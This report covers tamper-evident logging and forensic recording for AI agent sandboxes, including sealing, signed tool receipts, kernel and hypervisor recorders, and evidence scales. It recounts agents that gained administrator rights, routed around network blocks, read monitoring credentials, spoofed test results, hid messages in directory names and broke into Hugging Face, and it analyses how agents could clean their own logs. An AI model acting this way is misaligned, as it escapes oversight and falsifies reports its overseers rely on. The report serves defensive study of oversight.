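Many Linux machines already have software that uses evolving keys. Most distributions include systemd, which starts and manages the machine's services. Its logging component, journald, has been able to seal its log since 2012. An administrator has to create the keys first and store the verification key on another machine. By default, journald then seals the new entries every 15 minutes, calculates the next key and erases the old one.

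Journald generates its keys with a method that Marson and Poettering designed in *Practical Secure Logging* (2013). It uses about 35,000 keys a year at the default interval, and the method lets an examiner calculate any one of them without going through all the earlier ones. This saves time but doesn't make the log more secure.

Entries written since the last seal have no protection. If an intruder takes over at 8:35, everything up to 8:30 is sealed, but a message from 8:32 can still be changed or removed. A 15-minute interval between seals may be acceptable against a human intruder, but an agent that makes a call every four seconds makes 225 calls in that time, and could easily gain administrator rights and edit the log before the next seal.

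Journald's log sealing also had serious flaws for its first eleven years. In *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, Dörre and Ottenhues found three, all of which allowed a changed log to pass verification.

| Flaw | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The verification tool didn't check whether an old entry had a seal from the right period | An intruder could forge entries from any time in the past | Fixed in version 255 (December 2023) |
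| The tool accepted gaps between sealed periods | An intruder could remove the end of the log | Mostly fixed in version 255 |
| The tool didn't fully check the indexes used for searching | A filtered view could leave out sealed entries | Not fixed in version 255 |

Even with the second fix, if journald stopped and restarted during the last sealed period before a break-in, the entries after the restart can disappear unnoticed. The developers adopted a weaker version of the fix than Dörre and Ottenhues had proposed.

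NVD's *CVE-2023-31437 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, marks the third flaw as disputed and quotes a reported reply from the vendor "denying that any of the finding was a security vulnerability". That position is hard to accept for the first flaw, because the documentation says that sealing can protect the log from unnoticed alteration, and a tool that approves forged entries does not provide that protection.

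The keys worked as designed, but the program that checked the seals had errors. Users had no way to notice them because forged logs passed the check just as genuine ones did. Examiners should therefore verify a sealed journal on a separate machine with a recent version of systemd, and not rely on a filtered view alone. They should also be cautious about newer logging formats, which have had far less testing than journald.

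### The 2026 drafts for agent logs

In 2026, several developers proposed formats for agent logs as *Internet-Drafts*, which are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF publishes many of the internet's technical standards, but a draft is not an adopted standard. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless its author replaces it. Each draft includes a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". The IETF's page for *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) listed the March version as an individual submission with no publication stream.

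Sharif's revised version, published in August, is the most detailed of these drafts. It was written partly to meet the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk AI systems log events automatically. Each record identifies the agent, the action and the outcome, and contains the hash of the previous record. The revised version also requires some records to be made before the action. For instance, a high-risk system must record its decision to allow a payment before it sends the money, and should record the result afterwards. If an agent crashed its sandbox during an action, an investigator would still have the first record.

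However, a verifier can't confirm that a record was written before the action it describes. In the draft's example, a record of a tool call is labeled "pre-execution" but gives the call's duration as 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known before the call ended. This is probably an editing mistake, but the example would pass the checks that Sharif requires, because they don't compare the label with the duration.

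The draft's rules for signing records would also cause trouble for an investigator. The draft recommends that a separate component write and sign the records in more secure deployments. But its signing instructions still call for the agent's private key, and under its security section only records signed with that key are valid. Software that followed those instructions literally would reject an independent recorder's records.

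The closing record is recommended but not required. If it is missing, a monitoring system should add a substitute and label the session as a crash. An examiner who saw only the substitute might assume that the session had crashed, when someone could have removed the end of the log.

The draft also allows for deletion, which privacy law sometimes requires. A *tombstone* replaces the deleted record and keeps its original hash, so that a verifier can accept the break in the chain. The chain does not show whether the deletion was legitimate, so an examiner should treat each tombstone as a removed entry and ask who authorised the deletion.

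To protect privacy, Sharif requires the records to store hashes of a tool's input and output instead of the data itself. Someone with only the audit trail could see that the agent had called a tool but not which command it had run. An investigator who also has the full transcript can use the hashes to check whether anyone has changed it.

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) describes a single file that contains a session's log, an optional signature and a program to verify them. The March draft expired in September. A more serious weakness is that each entry's hash covers the tool's name, the time, the cost and four other fields, but not the tool's input or output. In the three-entry example, someone could change "3 tests failed" to "0 tests failed" and every hash would still match. Stone notes that shortening a long output therefore doesn't affect the chain. Hashing the full output before shortening it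 would be safer.

A recipient also needs a copy of the verification program from an independent source, because anyone who altered the log could have altered the copy in the file too. The draft acknowledges that "a malicious agent could fabricate actions and produce a valid chain."

*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) proposes a more compact alternative, a chain of signed *receipts* with one for each action. The draft abstract's claim that someone with only the receipts and the signer's public key can detect any deletion is too broad. A chain with its last receipts missing is still valid unless a closing receipt is required, and the signer could rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. Detecting either change may require a checkpoint from a witness.

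Sahu compares this format with at least five other drafts, so developers seem far from agreeing on one. For now, an organisation could reasonably borrow ideas from the drafts, especially making a record before each action and having a separate recorder sign it. Compliance with any of the drafts is weak evidence that a log is reliable.

### Who should sign a tool call

Some of these formats have records signed with the agent's key. A language model doesn't hold a key, so the key is usually stored in a file or in the harness's memory, where the agent's tools may be able to reach it. Under one proposal made after the July attack on Hugging Face, the executor would sign each tool-call record with a key that the agent can't use. *Tool Receipts*, described earlier, similarly has the software that runs the tools sign the records.

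In Hood (2026), the operator of the log also signs the records. The draft concludes that an agent "cannot forge its own audit trail" because it doesn't control the signing key. The agent can't forge the signature, but it can still get false content into the log if the operator signs whatever it reports.

The executor is better placed than the log's operator to sign, because it handles both the command and the output. How much its signature would help depends on where the false information enters. The table applies the proposal to cases from earlier in this report, assuming the key is safe.

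| Case | Would the executor's signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An agent reports the result of a tool call that never ran | Yes, because no signed record exists |
| Someone edits a result in the stored transcript | Yes, because the signature no longer matches |
| A harness leaves out or invents a model's reply, as in Dai and colleagues' test of aider | No, because the executor doesn't handle the reply |
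| Another program changes a test result before the executor receives it, as in their other test | No, because the executor signs the changed result |
| A script does something that its output doesn't mention | No, because the executor signs only the call and the output |
| An agent controls part of the executor, as in the OpenAI incident | No, if the signing part accepts what the controlled part returns |

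The last case is the most important objection. If another part of OpenAI's executor had signed the false results, "SPOOFTEST" would have had a valid signature, and investigators might have trusted it more than an unsigned entry. If the signing key had been in the part that the agents controlled, they could have signed anything.

A second signature can help if it comes from a component that observed the same event separately. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) allows the caller of a tool to sign the receipt as well. For example, if an agent calls an outside payment service, the service and the harness could both sign, and neither could later change the record alone. A command inside the sandbox may have no such second party, since both signatures could depend on the same output.

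Despite these limits, the executor should sign each record. Signing would prevent an agent from inventing calls or editing stored results undetected, which are probably the easiest ways to falsify a transcript. The key should be kept outside the sandbox, and the signature should cover the full request, the full output, the exit code and a sequence number. Sharif estimates that signing takes about 2 milliseconds per record, which would add about a second to a session of 457 tool calls, the average in the coding sessions mentioned earlier. Getting an outside timestamp would take 50 to 200 milliseconds per record, or up to a minute and a half per session, so it makes more sense to timestamp only the checkpoints.

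All of these methods detect changes made after an entry was written, but they don't show whether the entry was true. Suppose a faulty test program prints "0 tests failed" when three tests failed. The executor signs the line, the chain fixes its place in the log, and the witness stores a hash that covers it. If someone later corrects the entry to "3 tests failed", verification reports that the log has been altered.

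## Recording from outside the agent's reach

Signatures and hash chains are little help if the agent controls the recorder that writes the entries. Developers can make this less likely by moving the recorder outward, from the sandbox's kernel to the host, the hypervisor, the network gateway or a separate log server. Each move puts another barrier between the agent and the record, but the recorder usually captures less about what the agent was doing.

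### Five places for a recorder

| Place | What it can record | What would have to fail before the agent could alter the record | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the sandbox's virtual machine | Named processes, files and connections | The limits on the agent's account, or the kernel | Often a few per cent of running time |
| Host that runs a container | The same, for every container on the machine | The container's isolation | Similar, plus the work of separating one container's events from another's |
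| Hypervisor | Memory, disk blocks and network packets | The virtual machine's isolation | Software that can interpret the raw data |
| Network gateway | Destinations, times and volumes, and content if it can decrypt it | The gateway's own security | Slower traffic, and a loss of privacy if it decrypts |
| Separate log server | Whatever the other recorders send | The server's own security | Network traffic, storage and another machine to defend |

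The July incident at OpenAI tested some of these barriers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes two agents that separately gained administrator rights on 9 July in the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. A recorder in that machine's kernel would have been within their reach. When the second agent then tried to connect to the internet, network controls outside the machine blocked it, so it sent its requests through the package repository instead. A recorder at the network boundary could have logged the blocked attempt, but the later traffic would probably have appeared to come from the repository.

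An outside recorder is also vulnerable if the agent can read its credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including sensor credentials for its monitoring tool. This access does not show that the agents changed any records, but the credentials should have been stored where the agents could not read them.

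A separate log server has the most barriers around it, but it is a single target and can't correct a false entry that another recorder sends. In *CUSTOS*, Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues (2020) knew of no documented case of an intruder taking over a log server, but they considered such attacks likely because the software is complex and intruders have a strong reason to reach the server.

### Kernel monitors built for agents

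Several recent monitors use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe. Zheng and colleagues chose it for AgentSight because it let one tool observe both network traffic and system calls without changes to the agent.

*Agent-Warden* describes a monitor that marks an agent's process. The mark spreads to programs that the process starts, files they write, and any other program that later reads those files. In one test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine then read it. The agent's application log contained nothing about the second program, but the monitor linked that program to the script in all 120 runs, across two types of processor and two versions of the tool.

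In a timing test that repeated a cycle of starting programs and handling files 1,000 times, Agent-Warden added 0.2 to 1.1 per cent to the running time on a fast desktop processor and 3.5 per cent on a slower ARM processor. Both tests used scripted activity, so they show that the tool works as designed and adds little running time, but they do not show what share of a real agent's actions it would link correctly.

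The monitor can also make false links. When a marked child process ends, its parent receives the mark, even if the parent never used the child's output. Marks on files are kept only in memory, so they are lost on restart. The monitor doesn't cover network connections or some kinds of file access, and it has no information about the prompt that led to an action.

AgentLoupe supplies that missing context but slows the agent more. It increased completion time by 4.5 per cent when the coding agent Claude Code studied a repository, 8.0 per cent when it wrote a program and 7.7 per cent when it compiled one. These are averages of only five runs, and the model's response times varied. In a case study, an agent scheduled a job that the operating system ran after the agent had exited. The tool traced the job's network connection back to the original prompt, which a monitor that follows only the agent's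 own processes could not have done. *AgentLoupe* gives no rate for wrong or missing links, so investigators should still check each link.

Both tools depend on the kernel. Agent-Warden's design assumes that the agent has not gained kernel-level privileges, which might not have held for the two OpenAI agents that had administrator rights in their virtual machine. A kernel monitor is therefore best used as a source of detail, with its records sent off the machine as quickly as possible.

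### Reading a virtual machine from the outside

In *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003), Garfinkel and Rosenblum moved the monitor out of the machine it was watching. Their prototype, Livewire, ran alongside the hypervisor and inspected the virtual machine's memory, processor state and devices, a technique called *virtual machine introspection*. An intruder who took over the operating system inside the machine would still have to break through the hypervisor's isolation to reach the monitor.

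The hypervisor has access to every byte of memory, but the bytes have no labels. Researchers call this the *semantic gap*. Suppose an examiner wants a list of running programs. The kernel keeps a record for each process, and each record contains the address of the next. To read the list, the examiner's software needs the address of the first record and the positions of the name, process number and next address within each record. If a kernel update moves the name field by eight bytes, software written for the old layout will read the wrong bytes as the name.

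Livewire got this information about the kernel's layout from a modified tool for analysing Linux crashes. One of its checks was a cross-view comparison of the process list it rebuilt from memory with the list the machine's own commands returned. Like GhostBuster's, this check can fail if the intruder has changed the kernel's own records.

A monitor that examines memory once a second will miss most commands that finish in about a millisecond, as `touch` can. The hypervisor can instead pause the machine at chosen events, but frequent pauses slow the machine down. For agent sandboxes, introspection seems more useful as an occasional check on the kernel monitor than as the main log. It also helps after an alarm, because the host can copy the machine's memory without running a command inside it.

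### Recording a machine and running it again

An examiner may discover too late that nobody recorded the events they need. In the invented example of the test report, the audit rule covered program starts but not file writes, and `scratch.py` had disappeared. *ReVirt* (Dunlap, King and colleagues, 2002) addresses this problem by recording enough to rerun the whole virtual machine.

Most of what a computer does follows from its starting state and its instructions, so a recorder doesn't need to log it. ReVirt starts from a saved copy of the machine and logs only what could differ on a second run. This includes incoming network data, keyboard input, the time, and the exact point in the program where each interrupt arrived. During a replay, ReVirt supplies the same inputs at the same points, and the machine repeats the same instructions.

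With such a recording, the examiner could replay the sandbox to 14:04:40, read `scratch.py` before it disappeared, and see whether it ran the tests or just wrote "42 passed". The replay would not need the language model, because the model's requests reached the sandbox as input and would already be in the recording. During the replay, the examiner could also use a new monitor that was not installed in the original run.

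Dunlap and colleagues found that recording with ReVirt added at most 8 per cent to the running time of their test programs, and that one disk could hold several months of logs. The virtual machine itself slowed programs that made heavy use of the kernel by 13 to 58 per cent. These figures are from 2002 hardware. ReVirt also worked with only one processor. When several processors share memory, the order in which they use it can change the result, and recording that order adds much more overhead.

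A replay reproduces what happened inside the virtual machine, including any false information that came in from outside. If the part of OpenAI's executor that the agents controlled ran inside the machine, a replay would have shown which command really ran before "SPOOFTEST" appeared. If that part ran elsewhere, the replay would not have shown what it did, and the false result might never have entered the machine.

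### The interval before a record is safe

Most recorders queue events and move them to protected storage in batches. Until a batch arrives, someone who compromises the machine could alter its records. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) explains that sending each record immediately would slow the machine too much, so existing systems may wait tens of seconds. On a busy server, the exposed records can cover hundreds of thousands of system calls.

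Custos, HardLog and OmniLog handle this interval differently.

Custos uses an *enclave*, a protected area of the processor's memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read or change. The enclave adds each log event to a running hash. Other machines regularly request an audit, and the enclave signs the hash so they can check the log and keep a copy. Each event enters the hash in less than a microsecond, and after that nobody can change it undetected. But its content may exist on only one machine until the next audit, so an intruder could still destroy it.

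Paccagnella and colleagues tested Custos on 100 virtual servers, each of which audited four others every ten seconds. The gap between audits of the same server was under ten seconds in 98.4 per cent of cases and never exceeded 28 seconds. They then replayed a recorded attack on one server, in which the intruder gained administrator rights and erased the logs. An audit exposed the erasure three seconds after it happened. Other servers already had copies of the erased logs, except for the last two seconds before the intruder gained those rights, which contained the evidence of how the intruder did so.

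Paccagnella and colleagues configured Linux's audit system to record all the system calls they considered relevant to an investigation. With this configuration, Custos slowed four of their five test programs by less than 2 per cent and a scientific program that used every processor core by 6.4 per cent. These figures compare Custos with ordinary audit logging, so the slowdown would be larger compared with a machine that keeps no audit log. Custos generated 1.5 to 2.7 per cent more network traffic than sending the same logs to a central server.

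The copies are safe only if at least one honest machine has them. Suppose 50 of the 100 possible auditors cooperate with the intruder, and Custos stops copying a block of entries after it has four copies. The chance that all four go to dishonest machines is

(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) × (47/97) ≈ 5.9%

With 25 dishonest machines, it falls to about 0.3 per cent. This calculation assumes that audits arrive in random order. Paccagnella and colleagues also calculate a further, smaller risk that arises if the intruder can delay some audits.

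*HardLog* sends records to a separate audit device. Rare, security-critical events cannot proceed until the device has their records, while other records arrive within 15 milliseconds. The test programs ran 6.3 per cent slower on average. This might have saved some of the evidence that Custos lost. Someone has to choose the critical events in advance, but an administrator would probably include some of those involved in gaining administrator rights.

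OmniLog, presented in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), is meant to record more kinds of event and to protect each record as soon as it exists. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) groups OmniLog with HardLog as systems that send events to storage nobody can rewrite, and warns of substantial slowdowns when a machine produces many events. This doesn't necessarily conflict with HardLog's 6.3 per cent slowdown, which is an average over many programs. The warning also applies less to HardLog, which makes the machine wait only for critical events.

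| System | How long a record's content stays exposed | Measured or reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Custos | Usually under 10 seconds, at most 28 in the test | 1.3 to 6.4% over ordinary audit logging |
| HardLog | No delay for critical events, up to 15 milliseconds for others | 6.3% on average |
| OmniLog | No delay, by design | Substantial under heavy load, according to *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* |

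HardLog looks the best of the three for agents, because an agent can do very little in 15 milliseconds but a lot in ten seconds. It needs an extra device for each machine, though, while Custos needs only a suitable processor. But Custos can't tell a crash from a deliberate shutdown of the logging software, which would cause many false alarms in an environment like OpenAI's, where containers reset in waves.

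As with evolving keys, none of these systems makes new entries reliable once an intruder controls the kernel.

### HANSARD and its five capture points

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a design for groups of agents that may belong to different organisations. It starts from the problem that "the record is produced by the suspects", and assumes that an agent may anticipate an investigation and that part of the logging system may be dishonest.

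HANSARD places a recorder, or *witness*, at each of five points that an agent has to pass through in order to act:

- a request to the model
- a tool call
- a message to another agent
- a write to memory
- the delegation of a task

The witnesses are ordinary software rather than agents, so they can't follow instructions written in the log. They keep their signing keys in a protected environment similar to Custos's enclave, chain their entries together and regularly publish a hash that covers the log.

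Each witness numbers the entries in every channel separately. If the tool-call channel has entries 41, 42 and 44, an investigator knows that a tool call is missing, even if the message channel is complete. The system can raise an alarm as soon as entry 44 arrives. Detecting a missing final entry still requires a checkpoint.

The numbers help only if the witness is honest. Sardianos and colleagues accept that one organisation's records cannot protect against a dishonest recorder within that organisation. Investigators would have to compare those records with records from another organisation that handled the same events.

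The numbers also cover only the channels that have a witness. In July, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through the names of directories they created in the package repository. A witness for messages between agents would probably have missed them. The tool-call witness could have recorded the commands that created the directories, but someone would still have had to recognise the names as messages. HANSARD therefore requires the operator to publish a signed list of covered and known uncovered channels before the agents start work. Investigators could then tell whether evidence had gone missing or nobody had planned to collect it.

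HANSARD stores an agent's explanation of its own behaviour but never uses it as evidence that one event caused another, because a model's stated reasons may not match what influenced it. This rule is sensible for causes but would be too strict for questions of intent, where METR relied heavily on what the agents wrote in their reasoning. Investigators could still use the stored text as a lead.

Sardianos and colleagues call their proposal "an architecture, not a system". They report no working version, no test and no measured overhead, and they leave open whether running five witnesses would be practical at full scale. HANSARD also includes grades for how strongly a finding can be stated, which matter more for interpreting the record than for capturing it. The separate numbering is probably the part most ready for use, because developers could add it to existing recorders without building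 the rest.

### What OpenAI changed after July

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused some work that could run code or reach the internet, and announced new controls on 18 August. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI also made the changes because internal tests had suggested that Astra, a model then in development, might reach its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

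OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. It isolates their network traffic both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster, and is adding controls to stop a sandbox from changing its own network limits. If agents took over one sandbox again, they would still face a network barrier they did not control.

OpenAI is setting a common minimum for recording identity, network and administrative activity across its research systems. It is also adding sensors on host machines to detect unusual behaviour and attempts to gain higher privileges, and tripwires that no legitimate task should touch. Automated tests will regularly check whether these controls work.

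OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds a requirement to monitor models' reasoning. The requirement covers all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra-class models, it also covers other work with tools. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

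OpenAI already had such monitors in July, but did not run them on the evaluations involved in the incident. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this behaviour. The monitors also depend on agents continuing to write down their plans.

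These measures should make a takeover harder and help people notice one sooner, but they do less to make the records reliable. The August announcement includes a promise to improve the collection of security logs, but it does not describe a second, independent recorder for tool results or a copy of the transcripts held by an outside organisation. The false results that METR found came from an executor that agents partly controlled, so a recorder outside that executor would have been the more direct remedy.

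### Storage, privacy and lost context

Each server in the Custos test produced about 11.8 kilobytes of log data a second, or roughly one gigabyte a day. At that rate, 10,000 sandboxes running around the clock would produce ten terabytes a day. Sardianos and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires some operators to keep logs for at least six months. Six months of logs from those sandboxes would take up about 1,800 terabytes before compression or extra copies. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping the hashes, which are tiny, for years and the full content for a shorter time. An investigator can use the hashes only to check logs that somebody still has.

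Outside recording can also expose private information. AgentLoupe captures prompts and replies before encryption or after decryption, so its database may contain passwords, medical questions or a company's source code. A gateway that decrypts traffic creates the same problem. Copying logs to several machines, as Custos does, protects them from deletion but gives an intruder more places to find them. HANSARD addresses this by publishing only hashes and releasing the content under a legal process. Operators can also encrypt the stored content and keep the key away from the machines that hold the copies, although this makes routine searches harder.

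The loss of context is harder to fix with money or encryption. A hypervisor can record that a block of the disk changed, and a kernel monitor can also record which program changed which file, but neither record contains the user's request. When OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity requests on 19 July, nothing in the alert connected them to the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed three days earlier.

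Responders made the connection the next day by comparing records from the two companies. They found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package repository.

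## How much a log proves when the agent could have written to it

The same stolen credentials appeared in both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records, which is stronger evidence than either company's records alone. Investigators usually have to say how much stronger, and they also have the harder task of judging how much a single log proves when the agent could have edited it.

### Two scales for evidence

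Casey (2002), in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, proposed a scale with seven levels for data from computers and networks.

| Level | Evidence | Casey's label |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Contradicts known facts | Erroneous or incorrect |
| C1 | Highly questionable, for example because entries are missing | Highly uncertain |
| C2 | One source with no protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain |
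| C3 | Harder to tamper with, but too thin for a firm conclusion or inconsistent | Possible |
| C4 | One protected source, or several independent unprotected ones that agree | Probable |
| C5 | Several independent, protected sources that agree, with small errors | Almost certain |
| C6 | Tamper-proof and unquestionable | Certain |

Casey's 2002 scale rates the certainty of digital evidence from C0 (incorrect) to C6 (certain), and Casey found C6 inconceivable at the time. An ordinary system log entry is C2 and a cryptographically signed one is C4, but the signed entry falls to C1 if there is any sign that someone compromised the log.

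A murder case from 1995 shows what C2 means. The suspect's alibi depended on when someone had last configured a network device. The device took its time from a computer the suspect controlled, which also held the only log of the change. Investigators did not seize that computer in their first search, so they could never establish whether the time was genuine. Casey puts the time at C2 because nobody found signs of tampering but the suspect could easily have falsified it. The alibi remained unconfirmed, and the court convicted him. If an agent can edit its transcript, the transcript has the same weakness when someone offers it as proof that the agent did nothing wrong.

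The levels rate data, not the conclusions people draw from it. A record of an upload may be C5 while the conclusion that the agent stole the file is wrong, because a user asked for the upload. Casey (2025), in *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, revised the scale so that examiners rate the evidence separately under each competing explanation. In one example, a report stated as a certainty that a user had set a computer's clock back. Windows can save new content with an old file's dates without anyone changing the clock, so the examiner should have rated the evidence under both explanations.

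HANSARD, the proposed design for recording groups of agents, grades findings by what they allow an investigator to claim.

| Grade | Basis | What an investigator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A story pieced together from the records | Nothing yet; it only suggests hypotheses |
| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proof that nothing is altered or missing | What was recorded |
| E2 | The same, plus reruns that test what caused the harm | What caused the harm |
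| E3 | The same, plus independent witnesses in separate trust domains | Which person or organisation the agent was acting for |

Sardianos and colleagues expect E1 evidence to be common and easy to obtain, and they warn that people who use it to blame a named party would end up being confidently wrong.

For E2, investigators rerun the episode many times without a particular action and check whether the harm still occurs. This can go wrong when several agents could have done the same thing. Suppose agent A leaks a file, and agent B would have leaked it if A had not. Removing A from the rerun changes nothing, so A appears blameless. Sardianos and colleagues therefore also hold B to what it actually did, which was nothing. The leak then disappears when A is removed, and A counts as a cause. They also calculate how much of the harm depends on the combination:

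ρ = (effect of removing all the agents − sum of the effects of removing each one alone) / effect of removing all the agents

Here removing both agents always prevents the leak and removing either one alone never does, so ρ = (1 − 0 − 0) / 1 = 1. A value near 1 means no single agent was decisive. Reruns need a stable copy of the model, but a company may change a hosted model without notice, in which case Sardianos and colleagues would withhold E2. They also say that failing to find a cause never clears anyone.

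### One tool call, with sources added

Suppose a transcript records a tool call that uploaded the confidential file `prices.csv` to a supplier's server at 11:20:04. The next table shows the rating on both scales as an investigator adds sources that agree with the transcript. Casey's definitions leave some room for judgment, so another examiner might choose a level higher or lower.

| Evidence so far | Casey | HANSARD | Reason |
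|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript in a folder the agent can edit | C2 | E0 | One unprotected source |
| Plus the harness's runtime log in the same folder | C2 | E0 | One program wrote both, and the agent can edit both |
| Plus process records from the sandbox's kernel | C4 | E0 | A second writer, if the agent has no administrator rights |
| Plus a sealed, numbered record from a witness outside | C4 | E1 | The first well-protected source |
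| Plus the company's protected gateway log | C5 | E1 | Two protected sources agree, but one company runs both |
| Plus reruns in which the file stays put without the call | C5 | E2 | Casey's scale does not cover causes |
| Plus a sealed record from the supplier's own witness | C5 | E3 | A second organisation recorded the file's arrival |

The second row is the easiest to misjudge, because two files with matching entries seem to corroborate each other. The third row has a similar problem if the agent gains administrator rights, because it could then alter the kernel's records too, which would lower the level to C2.

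Disagreement between sources lowers the level. If the gateway log covers 11:20 and shows no upload, the transcript drops to C3, or to C1 if the examiner finds signs that someone edited it.

The two scales differ most at the third row, where Casey would call the upload probable and HANSARD would not yet count the same records as evidence. HANSARD limits how highly a finding can be graded by what the operator set up beforehand. Without sealed recording, every finding stays at E0 however many ordinary logs agree, and E3 also requires a standing arrangement between the organisations. This rule is too strict for deciding what happened. OpenAI has not said it sealed its July transcripts this way, so METR's findings would probably all be E0, yet the false outputs METR found plainly need an explanation. The rule makes more sense for deciding whom to hold responsible, where a mistake does more harm.

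### The probability of misconduct after a clean log

A scale ranks evidence but doesn't measure how far it should change an investigator's mind. Casey chose a scale over a calculation because there seemed to be too many unknowns. Casey did try a calculation with the clocks of 355 university computers. Five were more than a year slow. Excluding those five gave a margin of about 13 hours for the rest, a result Casey called "highly suspect".

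Others think forensic examiners give up on probability too easily. Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2020), in *Digital evidence exceptionalism?*, criticise a similar scale by Graeme Horsman, who had argued that examiners of digital evidence should stop trying to quantify uncertainty. They argue that a probability measures a person's uncertainty about a single event, so an examiner can assign one without a large body of data. They also object that Horsman's labels express an opinion on whether a conclusion is true, which is not the examiner's job at trial. Casey's "probable" and "almost certain" seem open to the same objection, at least in the 2002 version. A calculation with invented numbers can also show which assumptions matter.

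Suppose that 1 per cent of an agent's runs involve misconduct. An innocent run produces a clean log 95 per cent of the time, and a guilty run does so 5 per cent of the time. Of 100,000 runs, 1,000 are guilty and 99,000 innocent. The clean logs come from 94,050 innocent runs and 50 guilty ones, so the probability of misconduct after a clean log is

50 / (50 + 94,050) ≈ 0.05%

The clean log has made misconduct nearly twenty times less likely.

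Now suppose that a guilty agent manages to clean its log 80 per cent of the time. The log is clean in all of those runs and in 5 per cent of the remaining fifth, which makes 81 per cent of guilty runs, or 810. The probability becomes

810 / (810 + 94,050) ≈ 0.85%

The investigator started with a 1 per cent probability of misconduct and has learned very little. A more thorough log would hardly help. Even if it recorded every act of misconduct, the agent would still clean it 80 per cent of the time, and the probability would fall only to 0.84 per cent.

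A second log helps only if it can fail separately from the first. The table below covers cases where all the logs are clean. For simplicity, it assumes that an innocent oddity appears in both logs or neither, so innocent runs still give a clean result 95 per cent of the time. Each log has its own 5 per cent chance of missing misconduct that the agent has not erased.

| Logs examined | Guilty runs with this result | Probability of misconduct |
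|---|---|---|
| One log the agent can't alter | 5% | 0.05% |
| One log the agent can clean | 81% | 0.85% |
| Two logs the agent cleans by the same means | 80.05% | 0.84% |
| Two logs the agent has to clean separately | 65.6% | 0.69% |
| One log it can clean and one it can't alter | 4.05% | 0.04% |

If two logs share a weakness, the agent manages to alter either both or neither. Even a hundred clean logs with that weakness would leave the probability of guilt at 0.84 per cent, because all of them are clean in the 80 per cent of guilty runs where the agent succeeds. A single clean log that the agent could not alter would lower the probability far more.

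Before counting two logs as independent, an investigator should find out whether different programs wrote them, whether one password opens both, and whether both got their information from the same place. The last question is easy to overlook. Five secure copies of OpenAI's July transcripts would all have contained the same false results. Even independent logs can agree on a fact that doesn't settle the question. Casey's example is several logs that confirm which internet address an intruder used, when that address belongs to a relay and the intruder is somewhere else.

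Investigators also need to be careful how they report finding nothing. Casey's 2025 lecture lists three explanations for such a result: there was nothing to find, the traces were lost by accident, or someone removed them. Casey also warns against sentences such as "There were no communications between Mr X and Mr Z", since the examiner knows only that the search found none. Similarly, an investigator can observe that an agent's log contains no upload, but whether they can infer that the agent uploaded nothing depends on who could edit the log.

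### Why an incriminating entry keeps more of its weight

A log may be clean because the agent did nothing wrong or because it successfully tampered with the log. An incriminating entry has fewer explanations, because an agent rarely gains by inventing evidence against itself.

The same example gives a rough measure of the difference. Innocent runs leave a suspicious entry in the log 5 per cent of the time. If the agent can't clean the log, guilty runs leave one 95 per cent of the time, and finding one raises the probability of misconduct from 1 to 16 per cent. If the agent can clean the log, guilty runs leave one only 19 per cent of the time, and finding one raises the probability to 3.7 per cent. That is still nearly four times the original probability, whereas a clean log from the same agent lowers the original probability by only about a seventh.

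The weight of an entry as evidence depends even more on how often innocent runs produce it. An entry showing that the agent sent a password file to an unknown server might appear in only 0.1 per cent of innocent runs. With the same rates for guilty runs as before, the probability of misconduct is then 91 per cent if the agent can't clean the log and 66 per cent if it can.

These figures assume that nobody else could have written the entry. If another agent plants it in 1 per cent of innocent runs, the 66 per cent falls to 15. This is a realistic worry where agents share a system. On the July message board, for example, any agent could sign any name. Investigators of human intrusions have also suspected the wrong person. Casey describes officers who searched a suspected hacker's home in California and found only a frightened owner, whose computer someone else had broken into.

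Investigators also can't assume that an agent will act in its own interest. METR found that some agents in July took part in "self-risking experiments", in which they risked failing their own task to learn something useful for the group. Other agents acted as recruiters and looked for agents with little budget left. METR quotes one recruiter telling an agent that it had nothing to lose, since it had already seen the flag and would not score anyway. METR reports no agent that planted evidence against itself to protect another, but an agent that expects to fail has less reason to keep its own record clean.

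An entry can also look incriminating by accident. In a harassment case that Casey describes, a log suggested that the main suspect was logged in during one incident. The system had failed to record his logout, so his session appeared to have lasted more than five days. Process records showed that no program had been running under his account, and they implicated another user. The benchmark code at Hugging Face that resembled rootkits also looked incriminating by accident. In both cases the entry justified further investigation but was not enough to support a conclusion.

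### METR's argument from missing intermediate cases

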